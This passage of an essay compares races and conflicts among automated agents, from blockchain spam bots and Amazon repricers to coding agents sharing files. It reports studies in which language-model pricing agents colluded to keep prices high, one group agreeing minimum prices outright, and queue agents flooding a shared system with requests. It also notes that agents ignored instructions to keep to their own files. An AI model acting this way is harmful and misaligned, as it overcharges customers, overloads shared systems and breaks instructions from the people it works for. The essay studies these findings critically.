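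The decline was uneven. Spam fell by 40% after the first fee increase and 55% after the second, and other activity grew both times. Spam rose again after each of the next two increases, possibly because volatile prices were creating more opportunities. With only five increases in under three months, it is hard to say how much of the overall decline was due to the fee.

Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026) found in *There Will Be Spam* that most speculative arbitrage bots on Base and Optimism lost money once the cost of failed attempts was included. They also counted nearly 1.4 billion transactions on Ethereum, Base and Optimism that had no effect apart from the fee paid. These made up 37% of all transactions on Base. About a third of the no-effect transactions on Base had causes other than arbitrage bots, such as fraud and ordinary trades that failed.

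Wu and Öz studied Base from June 2025 to February 2026 and found that bots that searched for arbitrage by sending transactions made 23% of the arbitrages but produced 95% of the spam. In July 2025, Base began dividing its two-second blocks into 200-millisecond slices. Bots that searched widely then lost ground to bots that worked out a trade beforehand, partly because the searching transactions were larger and harder to fit into an early slice. The shorter slices also gave the bots that planned their trades fresher information.

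More frequent updates give bots on Base less reason to keep checking for changes, whereas batch auctions on a stock exchange would reduce the reward for speed by using longer intervals. The effects differ because traders in London have all seen the news and are racing to act on it, while bots on Base are also racing to find out what has changed.

In April 2025 Arbitrum began selling a head start instead. Its Timeboost system auctions the use of an express lane for one minute at a time and delays everyone else's transactions by 200 milliseconds. Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four other networks over the two months before and after the change. Repeated transactions fell on Arbitrum relative to the others, and revenue from failed transactions and the auctions rose. Their estimates for Arbitrum alone imply that repeated transactions fell by roughly 36% to 44%.

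A longer study, *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025), is less favourable. In its data, later extended to April 2026, three companies won 99.74% of the auctions and 30% of express-lane transactions failed. The price of a minute in the lane fell from $10–$30 to less than $6 after one company, which resells access to others, came to dominate. Across all of Arbitrum, the share of failed transactions dropped only from 13.8% to 12.6%.

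The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. When traders can buy access to an express lane, they have less reason to send duplicates to beat each other to the queue. But whoever wins the lane can still gain by attempting trades that will probably fail.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Language-model agents have produced a similar flood of requests in a setting with no trading. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

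A language model is far too slow to send 30 requests a second, so the agents wrote simple bots to send them. At that rate, one bot makes 108,000 requests an hour, and 22 bots could make about 2.4 million. The slowness of language models therefore doesn't protect a shared system from races between agents.

As with the blockchains, the queue had less capacity than the agents wanted, a request used almost none of the sender's resources, and the shared system bore the load. If the queue accepted whichever request arrived first after a place opened, frequent polling was also the best response to the other agents. By the formula at the start of this section, an agent that polled once a minute would beat a single rival polling 30 times a second only once in 3,600 tries.

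But the experiment had no equivalent of the fee that bots on Base pay for each attempt. A trader whose attempts cost more than they earn will eventually run short of money or give up, and a higher minimum fee makes that happen sooner. In Wang and colleagues' model, the number of attempts grows without limit as the fee approaches zero. If requests to the queue were free, only the speed of the machines would have limited how many they sent.

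The evidence that the agents were racing is also weaker than the evidence in the market studies. Anthropic describes the experiment in a few sentences and gives totals for only one run. It doesn't say how the queue chose between requests or whether the agents that polled most often got more of their jobs accepted. In London, the researchers could see who won and lost each race, by how many microseconds and for how much money.

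Anthropic presents the result as an example of conformity, the tendency of agents running on the same model to make the same choices. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a project the same name. The agents with the job queue may have started polling constantly because it is a familiar programming technique, without considering what their rivals would do. Giving one agent the queue to itself would test this. If it still polled 30 times a second, habit would be the better explanation, but a much lower rate would suggest that the agents had been responding to competition.

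The right remedy depends on the cause. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on how to share a resource, although it expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is. A forum could work well for agents that belong to one company and only need to take turns. It would probably do little for rival traders on Base, since each would gain by breaking the agreement.

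## Pricing algorithms that respond to each other

In April 2011, a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work of developmental biology, was on sale on Amazon for $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, explains how it got there. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its only rival for new copies, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by:

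0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

If the price rises by a factor of 1.268 each round, it goes from $100 to the peak of about $23.7 million in ln(236,987) / ln(1.268) ≈ 52 rounds, or about seven and a half weeks at one round a day.

Each formula made some sense by itself. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Bordeebook probably had no copy, but it had far better customer ratings, so it could hope to attract a buyer at a higher price and then buy profnath's copy to fill the order. Neither program had an upper limit. Prices stopped rising on April 19, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's formula lowered its own price to $134.97.

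Each program changed only its own price, so this wasn't quite an edit war. But it had the same cause as the dispute between the A-agent and the B-agent, since no pair of prices above zero could satisfy both formulas. Whenever one program changed its price, the other's price no longer fit its own formula. Prices rose if the product of the two multipliers was above 1 and fell if it was below 1. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any markup above 0.17% by the other seller would have sent prices up. If both sellers had used 0.9983, prices would have halved about every 204 rounds.

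Most sellers care about profit as well as their position relative to a rival, so they have a reason to stop cutting prices at some point, and sometimes not to start.

### Undercutting and jumping back up

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. A litre costs each of them €1.60 including tax, drivers buy from whichever is cheaper, and the stations take turns to change their prices, one each hour. If the first charges €1.70, the second earns the most by charging €1.69 and taking all the customers. The first then drops to €1.68, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches about €1.61, which leaves hardly any profit.

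At that point, a station can gain by raising its price back to €1.70. It sells nothing for an hour, but its rival will then move up to €1.69, and both can make money again while prices fall. Each would prefer the other to raise its price first, so both may stay at the lowest price for a while, as in a war of attrition. Economists call this pattern of sharp rises and gradual declines an Edgeworth cycle.

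In 1988, Maskin and Tirole worked out the theory of firms that take turns setting prices. According to Brown and MacKay's summary in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019), such firms can keep prices high even if their strategies depend only on what affects current profits, such as the rival's present price. They don't need to remember or punish the rival's earlier actions.

Real petrol stations behave much like the ones in the example. According to *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026), German stations went from one price cycle a day to seven or eight in the years after 2013, when the government began requiring them to report their prices almost immediately. By early 2026 they were changing prices more than 20 times a day.

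### A faster answer can raise both prices

When one seller can reprice faster than another, prices can rise even if both simply do what is best for themselves. This is the main result of Brown and MacKay, and a small example shows how it works. Two sellers offer similar goods that cost them nothing to supply. If seller *i* charges *p*ᵢ and its rival charges *p*ⱼ, seller *i* sells this quantity:

*q*ᵢ = 1 − *p*ᵢ + 0.5*p*ⱼ

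1. Seller *i*'s profit is *p*ᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ + 0.5*p*ⱼ), which is highest when *p*ᵢ = 0.5 + 0.25*p*ⱼ.
2. If both set their prices at the same moment, each price has to be the best reply to the other. That happens only when both charge 2/3, or 0.667. This is the competitive price for the example.
3. Now let one seller change its price once a week, while the other can answer within a minute. The fast seller will always charge 0.5 + 0.25*p*, where *p* is the slow seller's price. The slow seller therefore sells 1 − *p* + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25*p*), which comes to 1.25 − 0.875*p*.
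4. The slow seller's profit, *p* × (1.25 − 0.875*p*), is highest at *p* = 0.714. The fast seller answers with 0.679.

The last row of the table adds a fast seller that copies its rival's price exactly and has let the rival know it will.

| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at once | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
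| Fast seller gives its best reply | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Fast seller always matches | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the slow seller has much less reason to cut prices, because the fast seller will cut too and keep most of its own customers. Both earn more than they would at the competitive price, but the fast seller gains more because it undercuts the slow one. Prices rise without any agreement or threat, and would rise less if many customers bought before the fast seller responded.

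Matching is even more effective at raising prices. A slow seller whose price is always copied sells 1 − 0.5*p*, and its profit is highest at a price of 1, the same price a single owner of both businesses would charge. A shop's promise to match any competitor's price discourages competitors from cutting their prices, because they know a cut won't win them its customers, even though the promise may look like a bargain to shoppers.

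Brown and MacKay looked for differences in how often five large American online retailers changed their prices, recording the prices of allergy medicines hourly from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the retailers could change prices within an hour. One changed them daily, in the early morning, and the other two changed them weekly, just after midnight on Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest retailers made 13% and 34% more price changes on the same product over the next three days than they otherwise would have. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

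Those gaps fit the theory, but retailers differ in other ways, and a pharmacy chain's customers may care less about price. Brown and MacKay checked whether shipping costs could explain the gaps and concluded that they mostly couldn't. Using a model fitted to the data, they estimated that unequal speeds raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five retailers set prices at the same time. These estimates depend on how well the model describes shoppers, so they are less certain than the evidence that fast retailers respond to slow ones.

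Every firm in a trading race wants to be the fastest, but a retailer may prefer being slower than its rival to being equally fast, because equal speeds bring back the competitive price. In Brown and MacKay's example, a firm whose rival is just as fast would give up as much as 8% of its profit to slow down, even though the rival would gain more from the change.

### Programs that learn to punish a price cut

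Sellers can also keep prices high by punishing anyone who lowers them. In the two-seller example, suppose both charge 1 and earn 0.5 each. A seller that cuts its price to 0.75 will earn 0.5625 until its rival reacts, a gain of 0.0625. If the rival then drops to 0.667 for a while, the first seller can earn at most 0.444, which is 0.0556 less than it had before the cut. The punishment cancels the gain if it lasts longer than this:

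(0.0625 / 0.0556) × reaction delay = 1.125 × reaction delay

A rival that takes a week to detect a price cut has to keep its own price down for nearly eight days to deter it, while one that detects the cut within a minute needs only 68 seconds. A fast program can therefore deter price cuts with punishments so short that they cost it almost nothing.

Programs can learn this kind of strategy without instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes earlier experiments with Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the profit each one eventually brings. In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning programs learned to answer a price cut with low prices for several rounds and then gradually raise them again. Klein's 2021 study had the programs take turns setting prices, as in Maskin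 and Tirole's theory, and also found that they can learn to keep prices high by themselves.

Both studies acknowledged that the programs need a long time to learn, which makes them hard to use in a real shop. Learning to compete can be just as slow. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which programs that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. At one round an hour, even 100,000 rounds would take over 11 years.

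Evidence from real markets is more limited. Fish and colleagues cite Musolff's 2022 study of online sellers, whose conclusion is in its title, *Algorithmic pricing facilitates tacit collusion*. Tacit collusion means keeping prices high without an explicit agreement. The other main field study, by Assad and colleagues, covers German petrol stations. According to Brown and MacKay, it found that in places with two competing stations, prices rose only when both had adopted pricing software.

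Unequal speed does not easily explain the German result. If it were the cause, one fast station should have been enough to raise prices. Brown and MacKay suggest that the stations' programs were either colluding or committed to responding to each other in a way that kept prices up. Unequal speed may still matter at online retailers, whose customers don't have to drive past both shops.

### Language models that avoid price wars

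Language-model agents get a good deal of business knowledge from their training data, so they don't need years of practice. In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, two copies of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, each set prices for one firm over 300 rounds. Each copy was shown both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes for later rounds. The copies couldn't message each other, and nobody told them that their rival was a program. Their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

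Prices ended up above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions, each tested in 21 runs. When the instructions repeated that profit was the goal, the firms earned almost as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales, prices were lower but still high. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits barely changed prices, although a seller that cares less about the future should have less to fear from a price war.

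The agents' notes suggested that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". The agent then set a price higher than its original one by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount, so the loss of the original notes can't explain both results. Fear of a price war therefore contributed to the high prices, although the measured effect was small.

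Newer models still set prices above the competitive level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

Bichler and colleagues tried a harder test, in which the sellers offered identical goods and the cheaper one took every customer, so an agent could gain a lot by undercutting its rival even slightly. Language-model agents still kept prices high if they chose a new price every round after reading the full recent history, including the rival's prices. Agents that updated their plans only every 25 rounds, based on a summary of their own profits, drifted towards the competitive price.

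The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from reaction speed, because the groups differed in other ways too. The first group could answer a price cut at once, but the groups also received different information and chose prices differently. The first group named a single price, while the second wrote a list of probabilities from which a computer drew one.

When the researchers paired two different kinds of agent, some pairs settled into a cycle similar to the petrol stations'. One agent held a high price and the other learned to charge a little less. From time to time the first agent cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Both prices could stay above cost throughout, even though they never stopped changing.

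Anthropic used larger groups in its 2026 pricing game. Between three and eight agents paid the same wholesale price for the goods they sold, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent began the first round by saying that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without direct messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public price list.

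The messages are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence than they seem. Sellers with identical goods and costs should also charge the same price under perfect competition, because anyone who charges more sells nothing. The matching prices are stronger evidence the further they were above the wholesale price of 10. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion, which suggests that the gap was substantial, but it doesn't give the price or the number of games.

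### How far the experiments carry over

These experiments mostly use a few similar agents in a simple, stable market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when sellers differ, as they usually do in practice. Its agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, a model with freely available weights. "Patient" agents were told to consider long-term profits, and "short-sighted" agents were told to consider only immediate profits.

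| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The objection is serious. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only when all the local stations adopted pricing software, which also suggests that sellers need to be alike in some respect. But some differences do little to lower prices. A larger and a smaller version of the model kept prices 21% above the competitive level, with the smaller one following the larger. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when they gave the two firms different instructions.

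The results for five agents seem to conflict with Anthropic's report that groups of up to eight agents colluded. Anthropic used its own models and a public price list that may have made it easier to match prices, and its agents could have been more alike. The size of the disagreement can't be determined without prices from Anthropic's game.

High prices would be harder to sustain in a real market, where new sellers could enter, costs could change daily, and customers could go elsewhere or wait. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many such complications and that they studied only one length of game. Keppo and colleagues say that large-scale field data doesn't exist yet because firms only recently started using language models for pricing. For now, the experiments show that language-model agents can keep prices high without being told to, but we can't reliably estimate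 from them how often this happens or how much it costs shoppers.

### Allowing one price rise a day

Some governments have tried to limit how often sellers can respond to each other. In Austria, petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may lower them at any time. *Breaking the cycle* reports that the rule has been in force since 2011 and that Austria recently extended it to the end of 2028. Germany copied it on April 1, 2026, after the war in Iran drove up fuel prices.

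Jung and colleagues found that under the rule, the seven or eight daily price cycles became one, with a jump at noon and a gradual decline until the next morning. According to the German government's first evaluation, as reported in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, prices changed six or seven times a day, down from more than 20. A consumer service found that 2,995 of 15,240 stations had broken the rule, according to dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026).

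Prices changed less often after the rule, but they didn't fall. Jung and colleagues compared the two weeks before the rule with the two weeks after and estimated that stations' margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. These margins exclude wholesale prices and taxes, so the rising cost of oil shouldn't explain the increase. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* used a different method and estimated that petrol prices rose by nearly 5 cents. Neither study found a clear effect on diesel.

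The rule might raise prices for two reasons. First, a station that cuts its price at two in the afternoon can't undo the cut until noon the next day, so it has a reason to start high and come down slowly. The ADAC, Germany's main motoring club, found that one common type of petrol rose by just over nine cents a litre at noon and blamed the jump on a surcharge for this risk, as heise online's *ADAC* reports. Second, the rule lets every station raise its price at the same time. Without the rule, a station that raises its price alone loses customers until its rivals follow.

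The diesel result makes it harder to be sure, because the same stations sell both fuels under the same rule, and a general effect on competition should probably have raised diesel margins too. Jung and colleagues had no stations outside the rule to compare with, and the oil market was in turmoil. They also found that the effect on petrol weakened over time, so it may have been partly temporary.

Germany's economy ministry also objected that the study didn't account for how much fuel people bought at each price, RTÉ reported. This matters because margins fell between four in the morning and noon and rose for the rest of the day. If enough drivers switched to filling up before noon, the average driver could have paid less even as the average posted price went up. But not everyone can switch. *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit* (Siemroth, 2026) reports that before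 the rule, prices were lowest at about seven in the evening, which suited people driving home from work.

Austria has had the rule for much longer, but the evidence there is no clearer. *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) cites some studies that found benefits, others that found higher margins for oil companies, and a recent one that found no significant effect on prices. Unlike Germany, which publishes all stations' prices, Austria publishes only the cheaper half, which gives a station a reason to stay in that half. By September 2026, the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, was considering whether to abolish the German rule (ntv, *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?*, 2026).

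### Who pays for the truce

Fast responses can end a conflict as well as start one. Fast responses kept the prices of the fly book climbing because neither program accounted for whether anyone would buy it. Profit-seeking sellers may stop undercutting once they expect rivals to respond immediately. An edit war can end the same way if one agent responds so quickly that the other's writes are no longer worth making.

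Ending a conflict between agents can be good or bad, depending on who else it affects. In the two-seller example, a fast seller that matches every price ends the undercutting and raises both sellers' profits from 0.444 to 0.5, but their customers pay 50% more for each item and buy 25% fewer. Ending the conflict over the configuration file may leave the server with the wrong timeout.

Two sellers whose algorithms have settled on a high price can also be harder to notice than two bots in an edit war. Anyone could count the many reverts between Mathbot and FrescoBot, but the sellers may leave no such record. A regulator has to compare their price with the one that competition would have produced, which is easy to calculate in an experiment and very hard to know for a real shop.

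Asking an agent whether it will collude isn't a reliable test either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, its answer was no. A merchant who believed that answer could instruct a pricing agent only to earn as much as possible and still end up overcharging customers. Bichler and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should examine how a company has set up its agent, including what information the agent can access, as well as the model and its instructions.

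## Language-model agents that overwrite each other by accident

In a pricing game, each seller controls only its own price, but coding agents often edit the same files and agents that run servers change the same settings, so they can ruin each other's work even when they don't disagree. Database engineers solved most of this problem decades ago by making programs wait or start again. That wastes little time when a job takes milliseconds, but a lot when it takes minutes. In 2026 several teams published less wasteful methods for language-model agents. These prevent many accidents, but none can determine whether the A-agent or the B-agent is right.

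### Long thinking and wide reading

An agent's write can go wrong if something it relied on has changed since it last looked. Suppose an agent reads *n* files and thinks for *t* hours before it writes, while other agents change each file λ times an hour, at random moments. The probability that at least one of the files has changed by the time it writes is:

1 − exp(−*n*λ*t*)

If an agent reads 20 files and processes them for two minutes, and each file changes once an hour on average, there is a 49% chance that at least one file will change before the agent finishes. For a database program that read the same 20 files and finished in five milliseconds, this would happen about once in 36,000 tries.

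Both *n* and *t* are large for language-model agents. Lyu and colleagues note that agents search whole code repositories and list everything on a cluster of servers before they start work. Yang and colleagues stress the thinking time and point out that a faster model would reduce conflicts, just as a shorter database transaction would. Stale reads also stay in the agent's record of the session, so the agent has little reason to look again.

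Many of these changes are harmless, such as a new line in a log file, but others aren't. In an example from *S-Bus*, two agents read a file that describes a project's database, and a third agent then switches the project to a different kind of database. The first two write an update script and a set of tests for the old one. Their work is consistent but useless, and no error message appears. In a small test, also from *S-Bus*, four agents wrote to one shared item under last-writer-wins, and silent overwriting occurred in all 20 trials.

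### How many failures are really concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues argue that people often blame poor communication for failures that are really about simultaneous access to shared state. Their main evidence is a table that matches types of failure from earlier studies to causes. Most of it looks like this:

| Failure | Share of failures in the earlier study | Cause according to Yang and colleagues |
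|---|---|---|
| Agents submit an answer too early | 37.2% (Silo-Bench) | Nothing makes them wait for each other |
| Agents fail to reach consensus | 29.9% (Silo-Bench) | They create conflicting states at the same time |
| Agents are "misaligned" with each other | 36.9% (MAST) | Stale reads and inconsistent state |

(Silo-Bench is a benchmark for groups of agents, and MAST is a classification of failures based on about 200 records of agents at work.)

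The percentages are measurements, but the last column is the team's interpretation. An agent might submit too early because nothing made it wait, or because it wrongly decided that it had finished. Some misalignment between agents could come from a stale read or from an agent ignoring a message. Yang and colleagues describe their argument as a conceptual mapping and leave more rigorous testing to later work.

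Others have interpreted the same classification differently. Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) says the classification documents another class of failure, and that concurrency failures are largely absent because today's benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared state. A month earlier, Khan's *S-Bus* had cited it as evidence that consistency errors cause 23% to 31% of failures in one popular framework. Because these interpretations conflict, the estimate is weak evidence.

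Experiments that change how agents share files are better evidence. In one that Yang and colleagues cite, a team of coding agents scored 63.3% when each agent worked in its own copy of the project and 55.5% when they all shared one copy. A single agent scored 57.2%, so adding agents without separating them slightly lowered the score.

There is little evidence about how often such accidents happen in ordinary use. Khan calls finding records of them in working systems a research question, but reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own test for an open bug report. Khan also measured how often agents acted on outdated information in three experimental workloads, and got rates of 1%, 35% and 100%. Khan designed the workloads with the lowest and highest rates to produce extreme results, so the spread mainly shows how much the rate depends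 on the task.

### Two successful agents and a broken cluster

Lyu and colleagues recorded an accident on a Kubernetes cluster in which neither of two agents overwrote the other. Each service on such a cluster runs from an image, a packaged copy of its software. One agent had to repair services that were running a bad image. The other had to prepare a canary release of a service called geo by setting up an extra copy that would later receive a small share of the traffic as a test.

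1. A faulty update puts geo and two other services on the bad image.
2. The repair agent lists the services on the cluster and finds the three that need fixing.
3. The canary agent reads which image geo is using, which is still the bad one.
4. The canary agent creates the canary with that image.
5. The repair agent puts the good image back on the three services.

Both agents reported success, but the canary was left on the bad image. This triggered no alarm because the canary wasn't due to receive traffic until the next release.

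If the agents had run one after the other, the canary would have ended up on the good image in either order. If the repair agent had run first, the canary agent would have copied the good image. If the canary agent had run first, the repair agent would have found four services to fix. The actual result matches neither order, so the run wasn't serializable.

Giving each agent separate resources to change, a common way to avoid conflicts, would not have prevented this one. The conflict came from what the agents had read, since the repair agent changed only existing services and the canary agent only created a new one.

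Lyu and colleagues say that no stronger model would have acted differently, because every step was correct when the agent took it. That is true of the canary agent but less clear for the repair agent. The repair agent's final check listed the new canary, but the agent decided that the canary was outside the incident it had been asked to fix. A more careful agent might have looked at the image or mentioned it to someone. It had that chance only because the canary already existed by then.

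### Waiting for locks and starting again

The two standard database methods would both have prevented this accident. Two-phase locking makes programs wait:

1. Before reading something, a program takes a shared lock on it. Others can still read it, but nobody can change it.
2. Before changing something, the program takes an exclusive lock, which keeps everyone else out.
3. The program keeps all its locks until it finishes, and then releases them.

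In two-phase locking, a program first collects locks and then releases them. If two programs each need a lock that the other holds, neither can continue. This is a deadlock, and the system has to cancel one program's work and restart it.

Optimistic control lets everyone carry on and checks for conflicts at the end:

1. A program reads freely, and the system notes what it has read.
2. The program makes its changes in a private draft.
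3. When it finishes, the system checks whether anything it read has changed in the meantime.
4. If nothing has, the system publishes the draft. Otherwise it discards the draft and the program starts again.

When Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case, the two agents took 50.2 seconds one after the other and 53.1 seconds together with locks. Both agents had begun by reading widely, so the canary agent couldn't create a service while the repair agent had the list of services locked, and the repair agent couldn't change geo while the canary agent had a lock on it. They deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The system cancelled the canary agent's work, and that agent had to wait for the repair agent to finish before starting over.

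Optimistic control took 63.7 seconds. The repair agent finished first, and all three of its fixes changed things the canary agent had read. The canary agent's work then failed the check, and the agent discarded about 32 seconds of work although only one detail was wrong.

Agents that repair a live cluster can't work on a private draft, because they have to change the cluster to see what happens. Their work is also hard to cancel, since the changes have already taken effect.

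Khan found much lower costs for optimistic control than Lyu and colleagues did. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a form of optimistic control added only about 8% on one workload. The costs were probably lower because a conflict in Khan's system discards one model response, while a conflict in Lyu and colleagues' test discards all the agent's work on the task. If so, developers could make optimistic control much cheaper by checking for conflicts more often.

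### Telling the agent what changed

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, relies on something a database program can't do. A language-model agent can read a description of a change, decide whether it matters, and correct only the affected part of its work. The method has five parts:

1. Before the agents start, the system puts them in an order. The final result has to match what would have happened if they had run one at a time in that order.
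2. When an agent reads something, the system shows it only its own changes and those of agents earlier in the order.
3. Changes take effect on the real system immediately.
4. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the system sends the later agent a notice. That agent decides whether its plan depended on the old value, and redoes whatever did.
5. If an earlier agent's change arrives after a later agent's change to the same thing, the system rearranges them. It undoes the later change, applies the earlier one, and then puts the later one back.

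The last part works only if the system can undo actions, so every tool comes with an inverse, prepared in advance. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves a copy. Emails and payments can't be undone, so CoAgent holds them back until every earlier agent has finished.

The fixed order stops agents from reacting to each other's changes forever. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8. One agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. They start together and both write 4. If each received a notice of the other's change, they would both change their values to 2, then to 1, and so on forever. With a fixed order, only the second agent receives a notice. It changes *y* to 2 and both agents are done, with the same result as if the first had finished before the second began.

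In the canary case, the system sent the canary agent a notice as soon as the repair agent changed geo. The canary agent checked geo again and corrected the canary's image with one command, 6.4 seconds after the repair. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, one second longer than without coordination.

Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks, ten times with each method:

| Method | Speed compared with running one agent at a time | What went wrong |
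|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | 87% of trials ended in a wrong state |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | The agent misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time, and its success rate was within 5% of that method's. It was also nearly as fast as running the agents without coordination.

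The researchers took one task in each pair from an existing test suite and wrote the other to conflict with it, so the 13% success rate without coordination doesn't show how often agents collide in normal work. They tested only two agents at a time, on an inexpensive model, and CoAgent is their own system. The comparison between methods is still fair, since all of them faced the same conflicts, but locking and optimistic control should look better when conflicts are rarer.

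The team's proof that CoAgent's result matches the chosen order assumes that an agent always responds correctly to a notice, but the agents in the test failed to do so 5% of the time. The proof also assumes that every tool declares what it reads and changes. An ordinary command line doesn't, so CoAgent includes a separate agent that builds suitable tools on request.

### Checking every write

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler system, STORM. Each time an agent saves a file, STORM checks for conflicts and rejects the write if any file the agent has read has since changed. The agent then receives the current text and a list of what is out of date, and tries again without losing its earlier reasoning.

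The team tested STORM on 16 Python projects whose working code had been stripped out for agents to rewrite. These are the average shares of each project's tests that passed when the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Arrangement | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% |
| Shared files, with instructions to keep to one's own | 65.4% |
| Separate copies, merged at the end | 63.8% |
| Shared files with STORM | 82.5% |

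Agents were told to keep to their own files, but they often didn't, and they silently overwrote each other's work. Separate copies prevented this, but the agents made incompatible choices that nobody noticed until the copies had to be merged. This result fits poorly with the earlier experiment in which separate copies helped, so whether they help probably depends on how closely the parts of a project are connected.

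STORM's advantage over a single agent was less consistent with other models. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, it averaged 70.5% against 75.3% for a single agent, and with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 63.2% against 65.2%. It still passed more tests in total with both models because it did better on large projects. Adding agents made conflicts more common. Even when work was planned for at most four agents and 91% of tasks involved only one file, half of the tasks showed signs of depending on others.

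### What happened in large coding teams

Companies that run many coding agents have published accounts of what went wrong. These accounts are less rigorous than the experiments, because the companies changed several things at once and have products to sell, but the accounts cover much larger teams of agents.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, first let its agents choose their own tasks through a shared file, with a lock so that only one could update it at a time. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Optimistic control, in which an agent's write fails if the file has changed since the agent read it, was more reliable, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin blames the lack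 of a hierarchy, since no agent was responsible for the hard problems.

Cursor's later design used planning agents to divide the work. Each worker had its own copy of the project and reported back when it finished. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that this system reached about 1,000 saved changes an hour. It deliberately tolerated some collisions and errors. When the company had required every change to be flawless, many agents would try to fix the same small mistake and interfere with each other's attempts.

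Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. This first-arrival rule did little harm because it didn't matter which agent got which task.

Claiming tasks stopped helping when the agents tried to compile Linux, because it was one huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with an existing compiler and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so that different agents ran into different bugs. The agents could already handle ordinary merge conflicts, which were frequent.

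Anthropic later compared five of its models by having groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Agents proposed changes in pull requests, which became part of the game only when merged. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that agents merged and how much they worked on the same files. The sharing score is 0 for an agent that worked entirely alone and 0.18 for one that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another.

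| Model | Pull requests merged | Sharing of files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Hardly any |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

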